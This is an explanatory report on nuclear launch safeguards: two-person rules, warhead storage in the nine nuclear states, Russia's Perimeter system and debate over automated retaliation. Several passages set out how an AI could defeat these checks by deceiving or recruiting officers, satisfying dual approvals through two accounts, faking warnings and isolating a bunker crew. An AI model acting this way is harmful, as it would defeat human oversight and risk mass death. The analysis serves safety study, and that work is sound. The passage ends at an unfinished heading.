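The subject became more urgent in 2026 because of the war with Iran. On 7 April President Trump wrote that "a whole civilization will die tonight". In June the Los Angeles Times opinion article *No single person should have the power to launch nuclear weapons* (2026) called for presidents to consult senior cabinet members and legislators before any strike, when time allowed. It argued that officers' refusals probably would not stop a president willing to replace them. At the end of October more than 200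 organizations urged Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran (Common Dreams, *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran*, 2026).

Neither bill has come close to passing, and both were still in committee in mid-2026. Congress adjourned at the end of September until after the midterm elections, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, and any bill not passed by early January 2027 lapses. The administration has also claimed that Congress lacks the authority to impose some of the limits in last year's defense act, so it might contest a limit on nuclear use too.

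### Two people at every step below

The two-person rule requires at least two authorized people wherever someone could reach a nuclear weapon, a launch control or the codes. Each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong, so a guard who doesn't understand the work cannot serve as the second person.

Two officers staff each underground Minuteman launch control center. They keep the launch keys and authentication cards in a safe that neither can open alone. When a launch order arrives, both must agree that it is genuine, then turn their keys at the same moment, at switches too far apart for one person to reach both. A launch normally takes the votes of two such crews, or four officers.

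A submarine launch reportedly needs four people: the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer. The captain and executive officer must first take a key from a safe, which by public accounts they can open only with a code sent in the launch order, so even a united crew depends on somebody ashore. According to Knight-Boyle, crews lost the technical ability to launch without outside codes in 1997, when the Navy finished fitting a coded control device. Elliott's doubts on this point in 2005 may therefore have rested on older information.

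Bomber crews have more time and can turn back. At least two crew members must authenticate the order, and more than one must consent to arming a nuclear weapon for release. Commanders can launch the aircraft to protect them and leave the decision to attack until later. The United States does not keep its bombers on daily alert, so they would first have to be loaded, which would involve many more people and take much longer than launching a missile.

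The military screens for rogue insiders through its personnel reliability program, and commanders can suspend or remove people later. Members must report their own problems, such as a new medication or serious financial trouble, and worrying behavior by colleagues. In the mid-1970s the military removed roughly 5,000 people a year, out of more than 100,000, often for drug or alcohol abuse or poor conduct. The removals show that the program found problems, but not how many it missed.

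### Minot and the missile crews' exams

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded a B-52 with twelve cruise missiles that the Air Force was retiring. Six of them still carried nuclear warheads, which the airmen believed they had replaced with dummies. The aircraft stood overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require. The next day it flew to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, where a ground crew noticed the mistake hours later. For about 36 hours, nobody knew that the warheads were missing.

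Airmen in the storage area, the transport team and the flight crew should all have checked the missiles. The storage staff had replaced the official schedule with an informal one. The officer who inspected the load before takeoff looked only at the missiles under one wing, which carried dummy warheads. The later checks could have caught the first mistake, but people skipped them because they assumed someone had already checked.

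Airmen broke the rule requiring them to verify what a missile carried before moving it. The two-person rule then failed too, because airmen apply it only to weapons they believe are nuclear. The coded locks remained in place, and nobody had armed the warheads or ordered their use. But someone might have stolen or damaged the weapons while no one was guarding them as nuclear. The Air Force removed several commanders and barred dozens of airmen from nuclear duties.

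In January 2014, investigators looking into drug use found that missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing answers to a monthly proficiency test, some by text message. By the end of the month, the Air Force had implicated 92 of the base's roughly 190 launch officers. The pass mark was 90 percent, but commanders treated perfect scores as a condition for promotion, so even officers who could have passed had a reason to cheat.

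The cheating at Malmstrom showed two rules failing. The second officer in a crew is supposed to be qualified, but the tests no longer proved that he was. The reliability program depends on colleagues reporting misconduct, but many officers either took part or kept quiet. The Air Force said the cheating had not endangered the missiles, and no evidence has emerged of an attempted launch. Cheating on a test is also very different from helping to start a war. Still, the scandal showed that many screened officers could hide the same misconduct at the same time, for the same reason.

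### Why a second person helps

The protection from the two-person rule depends less on the number of people than on how independent they are of each other. Suppose, for illustration, that one officer in a thousand would take part in an unauthorized launch. If the Air Force pairs officers at random and neither influences the other, the chance that both would take part is one in a million. If a willing officer could persuade a partner one time in ten, the chance would be about one in 5,000, because either officer could be the willing one.

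Two copies of the same AI model are unlikely to be independent checks on each other. Because they have the same training, they would tend to respond alike to the same input. If one copy would wrongly approve a launch in one of a thousand situations, the other would probably approve it in that situation too, so the chance of both failing could stay close to one in a thousand. Using a different model as the second check would help, though two models trained on similar data might still share a flaw. A human partner would be more independent, provided they did more than accept the model's recommendation.

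Because the officers judge independently, either one can also block a valid order. If each refused one time in a hundred, about 2 percent of crews would fail to launch. The Air Force allows for this by giving several crews control of the same missiles. The officers' independence is limited, though, because both rely on the same message when deciding whether to obey.

The rule also depends on physical presence. Each officer can see what the other does, and the switches are too far apart for one person to turn both keys. Software can act through many terminals at once, so an AI that controls two accounts can satisfy a control that checks only for approval from both. But launch keys have to be turned by hand, so an AI trying to use a launch control center would have to deceive or recruit both officers.

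An officer who tried to launch without orders would risk prison, disgrace and perhaps a retaliatory strike on his own family. The threat of punishment also makes officers obey lawful orders, so it does little to restrain a president. An AI has no family or career to protect. Its developers can train it to avoid forbidden acts, and its operators can shut it down, but these measures might not deter a system that expected to escape detection. Commanders also lack the long experience of how AI behaves under threat that they have with people.

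## What is gained by storing warheads, codes and missiles apart?

When a warhead is kept in a bunker away from its missile, a crew that receives a launch order, genuine or forged, can launch only a missile with no nuclear warhead on it. This safeguard is cruder than a permissive action link, which opens for anyone who has the code, or the two-person rule, which fails if the same false message convinces both people. The separation does not depend on any computer, so nobody can undo it by breaking into one.

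States differ in how far they separate warheads from missiles and aircraft. In 1948 a civilian agency still held the American bombs. Other governments have put finished warheads in national depots, or in a bunker on the same base as the missiles or aircraft. Some reportedly store the parts of a warhead in different places. Specialists call a warhead "mated" once technicians have attached it to its missile. A headquarters can also hold back codes, but it can radio a code to a crew in seconds, while a warhead has to be transported.

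When a warhead is stored apart from its missile, somebody has to order it out of storage, custodians have to release it, drivers have to move it and technicians have to install it before it can be launched. This can take hours or days, and foreign satellites may detect it. Anyone who forged a launch order would also have to deceive all of these people until the work was finished.

People and paperwork can still fail, as they did at Minot. Staff may also use computers for inventories and transport orders. Custodians who believed a forged order to move warheads would begin to undo the separation, though they would not be launching anything.

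The latest public count comes from Kristensen and Korda (2026) in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. They estimate that the nine nuclear-armed states had about 9,745 usable warheads in January 2026. About 5,730 of these were in central storage and would need some preparation before use. They count the other 4,012 as deployed, meaning on missiles or at bases with operational forces, including bombs in bunkers near a runway. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads were on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian.

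### Russia's short-range weapons

Russia keeps the strategic missiles in its silos and submarines armed and ready to launch within minutes. Its army, navy, air force and air defenses also have shorter-range, non-strategic weapons, whose warheads, about 1,794 in total, all appear to be in storage. A separate department of the defense ministry, the 12th GUMO, maintains and transports Russia's nuclear weapons.

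Almost all the launchers for these warheads can also fire conventional ones, and Russia has used several nuclear-capable missile types against Ukraine. Keeping the nuclear warheads in depots makes a crew that fires such missiles every week much less likely to load a nuclear-armed one by mistake.

In December 2024 President Putin told his defense officials that it was important to keep non-strategic nuclear forces "on constant alert", though he may have meant only the launchers. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues write in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that they have seen no sign of Russia mounting these warheads on their delivery systems in normal times, and that doing so would be a significant change. They don't claim high confidence in their count, which relies heavily on satellite images and official statements.

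Russia may also be moving some of the warheads closer to their launchers. Since 2023, workers have added several layers of fencing and a new rail line to an old nuclear depot near Asipovichy in Belarus, where a Belarusian unit has nuclear-capable missiles. President Lukashenko says his country already holds dozens of Russian warheads, but no public evidence had confirmed this by March 2026. Warheads in that depot would still be separate from the missiles, but much closer to them.

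### China's move toward mated missiles

China has relied on separation longer and more thoroughly than the other large nuclear powers. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 620 warheads and stores nearly all of them apart from their launchers. Most are in a hardened complex in the Qinling mountains or in smaller regional depots. Special units look after the warheads and would send them to the missile brigades by road and rail.

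Analysts have described six stages of alert for China's missile bases. From day-to-day readiness, the bases would speed up their launch preparations and then move to maximum readiness. At the fourth stage, designated base commanders would receive authority to launch, but only on a formal order from the Central Military Commission, the top military body, which Xi Jinping chairs. A preparatory order would then give the timing, and the formal order would follow. A forged final order on an ordinary day would therefore reach a unit that had not gone through the intermediate stages and probably had no warheads.

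The arrangement also protects the leadership from its own officers. Xi has removed many senior commanders in recent years, including the heads of the Rocket Force, which operates the land-based missiles. Kristensen and colleagues think this makes him unlikely to hand over warheads to the military in normal times.

China may nevertheless have begun to mount some of its warheads on missiles. Kristensen and Korda estimate that about 34 warheads are deployed, but stress that this figure is uncertain. US officials have said privately that Chinese submarines on patrol may carry nuclear weapons. The Pentagon believes that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields, though there is no public evidence that these missiles carry warheads.

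The Pentagon expects China to adopt launch on warning, which means firing missiles after sensors detect an attack but before the enemy warheads land. It says Chinese satellites can detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert reaches a command center three to four minutes later. Ground radars could then confirm the warning. The Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* reports that China test-launched several long-range missiles in quick succession in December 2024.

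In a Chinese exercise in November 2021, officers told a launch battalion that an enemy missile would kill them in five minutes. The standard response was to evacuate, but the commander ordered his troops to launch on the spot. It is unclear from the Chinese account whether the battalion's missiles were nuclear or conventional.

Kristensen and colleagues caution that none of this proves a change of policy. China has long planned to arm its missiles in a crisis, and the new silos and satellites might serve only to protect the missiles from a surprise attack. A policy of launching within minutes of a warning, however, would require warheads to be attached already, so protection against a mistaken or forged order would depend on sensors, codes and crews instead of on keeping warheads and missiles apart.

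### India and Pakistan

India has about 190 warheads and Pakistan about 170. Analysts have long assumed that both countries store them apart from their launchers in peacetime. Kristensen and Korda still count no deployed Pakistani warheads, but they now count about 12 deployed Indian warheads, which may occasionally go to sea on a single submarine.

Warheads are hard to store separately from missiles on submarines. A missile truck can collect its warheads from a depot in a crisis, but a submarine that returned to port for them would lose the protection of being hidden, so it has to carry them on patrol if the patrol is to deter anyone. India had three missile submarines in service by April 2026, expects a fourth in 2027 and may eventually operate six to eight. It is also putting land-based missiles in sealed canisters, which Kristensen and Korda take as another sign that it may start to keep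 warheads on missiles in peacetime.

In Pakistan the pressure comes mainly from short-range weapons. Its Nasr missile, first tested in 2011, has a range of only about 60 to 70 kilometers and is meant to deter an invasion by Indian tanks. The launchers would have to be near the front, where they might lose contact with headquarters or be overrun. Warheads still in a distant depot would be of little use to them. Pakistani officials say the national leadership would keep control throughout, but in a war it would have to send the warheads forward early or risk their arriving too late.

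India and Pakistan fought their most serious conflict in decades in May 2025. India used conventional weapons to strike Pakistani air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear missions. Both governments took deliberate steps to keep the fighting below the nuclear level, according to Kristensen and Korda. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) cites the Indian strikes as an attack on nuclear-related infrastructure and warns that autonomous weapons using AI to plan their targets could carry out similar attacks and provoke nuclear retaliation. A state that believes its storage sites are in danger has a reason to move the warheads out of them.

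### British and French submarines

Britain does not store warheads and missiles apart at sea. One of its four missile submarines is always on patrol, with about 40 warheads mounted on its missiles. The missiles have no coded locks, so Britain relies on the crew to prevent an unauthorised launch.

Britain also plans for when no order can arrive. Each new prime minister writes a letter telling the submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letter stays sealed in a safe on board, and the navy destroys it unread when the prime minister leaves office. A commander would first have to conclude that the government had been destroyed, reportedly partly by checking whether BBC radio was still broadcasting. The letter resembles predelegation, except that it may tell the commander not to retaliate.

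Britain has said since 1998 that its submarines are normally at several days' notice to fire. The delay is a matter of policy, and the government could end it with a message. The crews are also under more strain, because maintenance delays have lengthened patrols from 60 or 70 days in the 1970s to as much as 150 to 200 days. Kristensen and Korda think the long patrols may have contributed to accidents and operating errors.

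France also keeps submarines at sea with warheads mounted on their missiles, and it stores cruise missiles for its nuclear bombers at air bases. The ten weapons for its aircraft carrier normally stay in central storage. Only the president can order the use of French nuclear weapons. A special gendarmerie unit oversees them for the government and is outside the chain of command of the forces that would fire them. This separates custody of the weapons from their use while keeping them fairly close to their launchers.

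### What separation costs

The main drawback is delay. A state that needs a day to arm its missiles cannot fire them before an incoming attack lands. It must be sure that enough warheads, launchers and roads would survive the attack, or that it would see war coming in time to arm them.

Storing warheads in depots also concentrates them. If a state kept 150 warheads in five depots, an enemy that knew the locations could try to destroy or seal off five places, perhaps with conventional weapons, instead of hunting for 150 scattered missiles. Moving the warheads in a crisis reduces that danger, but it puts them on roads and railways, where they are easier to steal or attack. An enemy watching by satellite might also conclude from the convoys that it was about to be attacked.

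A study of how China manages its warheads, described in The Washington Times (2026), found that an enemy might have more opportunities in the coming years to block warheads on their way to the new silo fields. It also reported lax storage procedures and outdated computers at some facilities, which an enemy could attack to stop missiles from launching. An AI that got into those computers might be able to disable part of the arsenal, but it would be much further from being able to launch anything.

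Kristensen and colleagues think China can deter an attack while storing its warheads apart from its missiles. A nuclear attack would probably follow a period of rising tension, which would leave time to mate the warheads to the missiles. Chinese launchers are also spread through mountain tunnels, and even a large nuclear power could not be sure of destroying all of them. Their argument is weaker for a small country with few places to hide its launchers. It also assumes that leaders would recognize the danger in time and that the warheads could still reach the launchers.

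Larger arsenals make governments less willing to accept these drawbacks. Several states now have missiles that carry multiple warheads, each aimed at a different target, so one missile can threaten up to ten silos. Leaders who fear losing their missiles that way may want to fire them first. The United States and Russia give this as a reason for keeping missiles on high alert, and China is developing a similar posture.

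The last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces, New START, expired in February 2026. Russia has said it will keep to the limits for now. If it stopped, it could increase its deployed force by up to 60 percent with warheads from storage. It could arm bombers within hours or days and submarines over several months, but adding warheads to its land-based missiles could take years.

AI may add to the pressure against separate storage. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that a state afraid of falling behind in AI may doubt that its weapons would survive a first strike, and may turn to launch on warning. Better tools for finding hidden launchers would give it some reason to do so. A state that did so would have to keep warheads on its missiles, so AI would have weakened physical separation without penetrating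 any nuclear system.

### How the nine states compare

The table uses Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. The entries on locks and authority come mostly from official statements and press accounts that outsiders cannot check. The evidence is best for the United States, Britain and France, somewhat weaker for Russia, then China, and poorest for the other four.

| State | Mated or separate | Coded locks | Who can order use | Evidence |
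|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Missiles mated; about 1,770 warheads deployed, including bombs at air bases, and 1,930 stored | Yes, on bombs; launch codes for missiles | President alone | Good |
| Russia | Strategic missiles mated; about 1,796 deployed and 2,604 stored, including all non-strategic warheads | Some technical controls reported | President, reportedly with the defense minister or chief of the general staff cosigning; Perimeter could pass on orders after an attack | Fair; weak for non-strategic weapons |
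| Britain | Mated on submarines; about 120 deployed, of which 40 at sea, and 105 stored | None on submarine missiles | Prime minister; sealed letter if the government is destroyed | Good on policy, less so on numbers |
| France | Mated on submarines; about 280 deployed and 10 stored | Reported, details secret | President | Fair to good |
| China | Mostly separate; perhaps 34 deployed and 586 stored | Unclear | Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi | Moderate |
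| India | Mostly separate; perhaps 12 deployed and 178 stored | Unclear | Political council chaired by the prime minister | Weak |
| Pakistan | Separate; about 170 stored | Officials say yes; unverified | National Command Authority, chaired by the prime minister, with strong military influence | Weak |
| North Korea | Probably separate; about 60 warheads | Unknown | Kim Jong Un; a 2022 law also provides for automatic retaliation | Very weak |
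| Israel | Probably separate; about 90 warheads | Unknown | Probably the prime minister, perhaps with other ministers | Very weak; Israel does not confirm having the weapons |

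## What is Russia's Perimeter system, and how automatic is it?

Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, is a Soviet system, still in Russian service, for sending launch orders to nuclear missiles after an attack has destroyed the country's leadership. It changes who can give a launch order and how the order reaches the missiles. Protection against a wrongful launch depends on both, because Russia keeps warheads on its long-range missiles at all times instead of storing them separately.

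Soviet planners feared that an American first strike would kill their leaders, or cut them off, before they could respond. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) traces the problem to a choice made in the late 1960s, when a high-level commission recommended that the country absorb a nuclear attack and then retaliate with whatever survived. Launching on warning looked too risky because Soviet radars could not detect American missiles early enough to give the leaders time to decide. Retaliating after an attack required only a small part of the force. One Soviet document assumed that about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive and could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

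Surviving missiles were useless, however, if nobody was left to order a launch or no link could carry the order. The United States addressed the same danger with predelegation. Soviet leaders disliked that solution, according to Blair, because their political system kept control at the top. Work on Perimeter began in 1974. The danger grew later, when the United States deployed submarine missiles that could hit command bunkers at short notice.

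### From a crisis to a launch order

In peacetime the Soviet command system physically could not carry out a launch order until the leaders sent what Podvig calls a preliminary command. If the early-warning system raised a serious alarm, the General Staff, the top military headquarters, would connect the political and military leaders in a conference call. The general secretary almost certainly could not order a launch alone. If those on the call agreed, they would send the preliminary command from portable terminals, the Soviet equivalent of the American "football".

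The preliminary command did not launch anything. The General Staff would then wait for proof of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the leaders could still decide not to retaliate. The preliminary command also authorized a reserve command post to order a launch if the leaders and the General Staff's own command post were lost, which was the situation Perimeter was built for.

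Colonel Valery Yarynich, a communications specialist who helped develop Perimeter, told Wired magazine how it worked. A senior official had to switch it on in a crisis. Sensors for ground shock, radiation and air pressure then looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If they detected one, the system checked its links to the General Staff. If the links still worked and no further sign of attack came for some time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shut down on the assumption that someone who could order a launch was still alive. If the links were dead, launch authority passed to the officers on duty in a protected bunker.

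The journalist David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the late Cold War arms race, adds that three officers sat in this bunker, a globe-shaped chamber deep underground. If they decided to retaliate, they would fire small command rockets that carried radio transmitters instead of nuclear warheads. The rockets would fly across the country, broadcasting the launch order to the surviving missiles.

Blair (1993) gave the fullest early account of Perimeter in the West in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, a newspaper article based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system. He reported that the General Staff's message contained part of the codes that unlock the missiles, so the radio station near Moscow could not assemble a complete launch order without it. Once it had the message, the station would send the order through a buried antenna to the command rockets, which might be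 hundreds of miles away. Each rocket would fly for about 30 minutes and signal directly to the missiles, which would fire without any action by their crews.

### Could the system bypass people?

Perimeter might bypass both the crews who look after the missiles and the officers who decide whether to launch. Accounts agree fairly well that it can bypass the crews. Podvig says that command rockets can send the launch order to individual silos without going through any level of command in between.

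In the early 1990s an American defense contractor interviewed several former Soviet officials, including Varfolomei Korobushin, Andrian Danilevich, Vitaly Katayev and Viktor Surikov. Their answers about Perimeter's launch decision conflicted with each other and with other accounts.

| Source | Position | Who decides to launch |
|---|---|---|
| Korobushin, 1992 | Former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces | Nobody, once leaders have switched the system on; sensors trigger the launch |
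| Danilevich, 1992 | General Staff adviser on doctrine | The Soviets considered automatic triggers but rejected them as too dangerous |
| Katayev, 1993 | Communist Party official for strategic arms | Not completely automatic; people would activate it in a crisis |
| Surikov, 1993 | Deputy head of a missile research institute | Engineers designed an automatic version, but a senior marshal rejected it |
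| Blair, 1993 | American researcher | A small team carries out mechanical steps; everything else is automatic |
| Yarynich | Soviet developer | The duty officers in the bunker |
| Hoffman | American journalist | Three duty officers |
| Podvig, 2025 | Independent analyst of Russian forces | Somebody in the chain of command; how much freedom they have is unknown |

Korobushin gave the clearest testimony that Perimeter was fully automatic, but Surikov said that the marshal rejected the automatic design on Korobushin's advice. Blair later called the system "semi-automatic", which is closer to what Yarynich and Hoffman described.

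A paper written at the time, in 1985, is better evidence than these recollections. Podvig (2006), *Dr. Strangelove meets reality*, published the paper, which was by Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Communist Party's department for military industry. Belyakov complained that nobody had paid enough attention to a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system", which the top leadership would activate in a crisis. He wanted to notify the enemy when it was activated, presumably to discourage an attack on the leadership.

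Perimeter entered service in the same year. Belyakov would hardly have complained that officials were neglecting a fully automatic system if they had just put one into service. Podvig concludes that the idea never won enough support and that the Soviet command system never operated this way. He also thinks Blair confused missiles that can fire without their crews with a machine that decides when to fire.

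The evidence therefore suggests that some people switch the system on and others make the final decision to launch. There is much less evidence about how free the second group is to refuse. An officer ordered to launch whenever certain conditions appear on a console is technically a human in the loop, but contributes little judgment. No public document shows the bunker crew's instructions.

### Tests and present condition

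Engineers flew the command rocket seven times between 1979 and 1986, with six successes and one partial success. In an exercise on 13 November 1984, a simulated war room in Leningrad sent the activating message to a radio station near Moscow, which sent a launch order to a command rocket at a test site in southern Russia. As the rocket flew, it relayed the order to a long-range missile in Kazakhstan, which launched from its silo toward a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked both launches, 40 minutes apart, but at first saw nothing unusual in them.

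Perimeter went on duty in January 1985. A 2012 tribute to Yarynich in West Hawaii Today calls it "partially automatic" and says he took over the project when it was in trouble. He later joined a General Staff research group, where his computer models convinced him that command systems were more vulnerable than rockets or warheads.

Russian officers have said several times that the system still exists. Sergei Karakayev, the commander of the missile forces, confirmed it in a 2011 newspaper interview. In November 2018 Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of those forces, gave an interview about American plans to leave the treaty banning ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. According to a Russian news agency's report, translated in Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*, Perimeter "has been modernized". Yesin worried that it might stop being effective if the United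 States put such missiles in Europe, and said Russia would then have to consider striking first.

Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, alluded to Dead Hand in a public quarrel with President Trump in the summer of 2025. Trump responded on 1 August by announcing that he had repositioned two nuclear submarines. Remarks like Medvedev's don't show how the system works, and Russian officials gain from leaving an enemy unsure. No public evidence shows whether the modernization changed people's role in the system or added any AI.

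### What an AI would have to falsify

An AI trying to cause a launch through Perimeter would need several things to go wrong together. *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a RAND paper by Barrett, sets them out as a fault tree, a diagram that traces a disaster back to the events that must combine to cause it. Russian leaders must believe they are in a crisis and switch the system on. The system must register what looks like a nuclear explosion near Moscow and lose contact with the leadership at about the same time. Finally, the operator must let the launch go ahead.

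Activation is the hardest step for an outsider to take. The leaders must agree to it, and according to Blair, their message supplies part of the codes. Without that message, an AI that fooled every sensor would still have no valid order to send. But Podvig notes that the threshold for this preliminary command is "not prohibitively high", because it is not a launch order. A false warning from an AI might therefore frighten the leaders into switching the system on as a precaution.

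Once Perimeter is on, a loss of contact without a nuclear explosion should not lead to a launch. Of these two conditions, an AI could more plausibly cause the loss of contact, because network failures and cyberattacks can break communications. A nuclear explosion is harder to fake because the sensors measure different physical effects. Natural events such as asteroid explosions can resemble one. Barrett cites a study that counted about eight asteroid explosions a year worldwide with the energy of at least one kiloton of TNT, and about one a year of at least 20 kilotons. Very few would occur near Moscow, and an AI cannot arrange them.

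Requiring both signals, like requiring two launch officers, helps only if the two fail independently. A real nuclear explosion near Moscow, set off by terrorists or by a country other than the United States, would produce both signals at once. An intruder who reached the computers that combine the sensor readings and the link status might also produce both. Adding more sensors would not prevent this kind of common-cause failure.

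Barrett describes Perimeter as a closed network, separate from the internet, but does not think this makes it safe. People carry data into closed networks on removable drives. In 2008 a foreign intelligence agency got into classified American military systems after someone put an infected drive into a laptop. This is not evidence that anyone has entered Perimeter.

### What the bunker crew adds

The crew is the last obstacle to a launch. The officers would probably feel a large explosion nearby, so they might be suspicious of an attack that appeared only on their console. They can also choose not to launch. During a Soviet false alarm in 1983, an officer judged that his equipment was wrong, although he was still in touch with his superiors and could check other evidence.

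The bunker crew would have less information. Barrett imagines an official in the bunker during a crisis, two days after Russia has raised its nuclear alert. A terrorist bomb explodes near Washington, and two minutes later another explodes near Moscow. The official feels the shock and sees the sensors register a nuclear explosion. The links to headquarters and the ordinary radio and television have gone silent. The system allows a launch within the next hour. He does not know about the explosion near Washington, which would make an American attack a much less likely explanation.

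An AI could exploit the same ignorance without anything so elaborate. The officers have authority only when their superiors can't be reached, so they can't call them to check. If the AI cut their links to command and also controlled the remaining information, the crew would have to rely on what they could feel through the rock and on their own willingness to wait.

A false order that reached Perimeter's command rockets could launch most of the missile force, and Blair expected a "massive salvo". An ordinary order has to pass through command posts and crews, where somebody may question it or the equipment may fail. Perimeter's designers removed those steps because an enemy might have destroyed them, so nobody at the missiles would check the order.

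The size of a mistaken launch also affects the response. According to Podvig, Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate for a single missile or even a single nuclear explosion, presuming it was accidental. If a country launched its whole force, the other side would have little reason to hold back.

### The case for Perimeter

Yarynich saw the system as a restraint on Soviet leaders. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch on Perimeter and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died. Without it, he would have to choose within minutes between launching on evidence that might be false and perhaps losing the ability to respond. This may also explain why the Soviets kept a deterrent secret. Barrett suggests that it was aimed mainly at Soviet generals, who might otherwise have pressed to strike first or launch on warning.

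If leaders do wait, Perimeter makes Russia less vulnerable to an AI that falsifies early-warning data. Besides faking missile tracks, the AI would have to fake signs of explosions and isolate the leadership. Barrett accepts that a reliable Dead Hand could be safer than launch on warning, provided that its sensors could distinguish an American attack from a terrorist bomb, a third country's attack or a meteorite, and that nobody could tamper with it.

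Russia has kept the faster option of launching on warning, however. Since 2020, its published doctrine has allowed nuclear use on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way, and a 2024 revision extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other weapons. Podvig thinks the doctrine may be meant to keep attackers guessing, and that Russia probably still prefers to wait. If he is wrong, Russia runs the risks of Perimeter without the extra time that was supposed to justify them.

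### The American radio rockets

The United States also had rockets that could broadcast launch orders. The Emergency Rocket Communications System consisted of six Minuteman missiles in Missouri, each carrying a radio transmitter in place of a warhead. According to Blair, an airborne command post would normally radio the launch order to the missile crews. The crews of the six special missiles would record themselves reading the order aloud, then fire the rockets, which would broadcast the recording over a wide area. Blair says the Air Force chose officers with deep, resonant voices to do this.

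The airborne command post had some ability to load a message and fire the rockets itself, but the system was far more reliable when the underground crews operated it. Nobody recorded the message until a launch order had arrived. The rockets broadcast an order that a person had already given, and no sensor could start the process. Crews who heard the broadcast still had to authenticate it and launch their own missiles, whereas Perimeter's signal could fire a missile directly. The Air Force retired the system in 1991.

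In 1993 Blair argued that the real American equivalent of Perimeter was predelegation, the advance granting of launch authority to commanders, because that authority applied in roughly the circumstances that Perimeter's sensors looked for. The two systems differ in how many people an AI would have to deceive and what those people could check. An American general in an aircraft might be able to contact other commanders, while three officers in a sealed bunker might not be able to contact anyone. Blair also warned that the American airborne post was vulnerable to the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion. He had served in the unit that flew it and said that nobody there had much confidence it would survive.

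### Calls for an automated American system

In 2019 Curtis McGiffin and Adam Lowther, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, argued in War on the Rocks that faster and stealthier weapons were shrinking the time a president would have to respond to an attack. Their article, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, proposed a command system that would use AI to detect an attack and direct a response that people had decided on beforehand. They repeated the call in 2024 in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, pointing to China's growing arsenal, Russia's nuclear threats and North Korea's nuclear expansion. They wrote that nobody knows whether the present command system would let a president make a timely and accurate decision to retaliate.

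O'Brien (2019) replied within weeks, in *Whither Skynet?*, that an American Dead Hand "should remain a dead issue". One weakness in the proposal is that it combines two needs, helping a president decide in time and ensuring retaliation. A living president with too little time needs faster and more reliable information, which AI might help provide without any power to launch. Perimeter instead makes a quick decision less necessary, by ensuring that somebody can retaliate later.

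The United States also needs such a system less than the Soviet Union did. Its submarines at sea would survive a surprise attack, and airborne command posts can take over if the Pentagon's command center is destroyed. The strongest remaining argument for an automated response is that an attack might kill the president and leave officers unsure who had succeeded him. Automation would allow retaliation without an order from the successor, but uncertainty about who is in command is also a reason to wait.

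An AI system in this role would have to recognize a large nuclear attack on the United States, which has never occurred, so developers could train and test it only on simulations. If its goals turned out to differ from those its developers intended, it would already have a path to the weapons. So would another AI that corrupted its data. The conditions Yarynich lists are crude, but engineers can examine each one and know what would satisfy it.

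### North Korea's law

In September 2022 North Korea adopted a law giving Kim Jong Un sole control of its nuclear forces. Under its third article, if an attack endangers the command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately". The purpose resembles that of Belyakov's notification, to persuade enemies that killing the leader would not prevent retaliation.

The word "automatically" in North Korea's law could refer to a standing order to commanders, a form of predelegation, rather than to a machine. North Korea has shown no network of sensors and command rockets like Perimeter's, and a standing order would be much easier to arrange. Under such an order, an AI would have to convince officers that the command system was under attack, but not that a nuclear weapon had exploded. The law requires only that the system be in danger, which is a lower threshold than Perimeter's.

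The news site Political Bytes (2026) reported in May that North Korea had amended its constitution in March to require a nuclear strike if a foreign power killed Kim. But the sentence it quoted comes from North Korea's nuclear law, so the claim about the constitution needs better confirmation.

### Does an automated threat work better?

A government might automate retaliation partly to make its threats more believable. Using nuclear weapons against a country that can strike back is usually irrational, so an enemy may doubt the threat. A machine that will launch regardless of the consequences removes that reason for doubt, much as a driver in a game of chicken might show he can't swerve by throwing away the steering wheel.

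In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested this idea with survey experiments on one sample of British members of Parliament and two representative samples of the British public. Respondents read about a future in which Russia invades Estonia and warns NATO countries, including Britain, against giving the Estonians certain kinds of military help. The researchers randomly varied whether the warning was an ambiguous threat that did not explicitly mention nuclear weapons, an explicit nuclear threat under human control, or an explicit nuclear threat that an automated system would carry out.

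Explicit nuclear threats, automated or not, were more credible and more effective than ambiguous ones. Respondents thought nuclear use was more likely if NATO crossed the line, and they were more willing to give in. Automation had a weaker added effect. All three samples showed some evidence that it made a threat more credible or more effective, but Schwartz and Horowitz call this evidence "somewhat inconsistent".

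Automating the threat also had drawbacks for the country making it. Compared with the ambiguous threat, the automated one made the public see Russia as more dangerous, support higher military spending and become less favorable to nuclear disarmament. The public also thought an automated threat was more likely than a human-controlled one to lead to accidental nuclear use. The members of Parliament showed no such difference, and politicians would be the ones deciding how to respond.

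The experiments measured reactions to a written scenario rather than decisions in a real crisis. Respondents also accepted the automated system's existence as part of the scenario, whereas a real government would want evidence that it existed and that nobody could switch it off. Providing that evidence might require revealing how the system works, which would help an AI or another intruder find a way to trigger it.

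## What weaknesses have been documented in US ICBM launch control?

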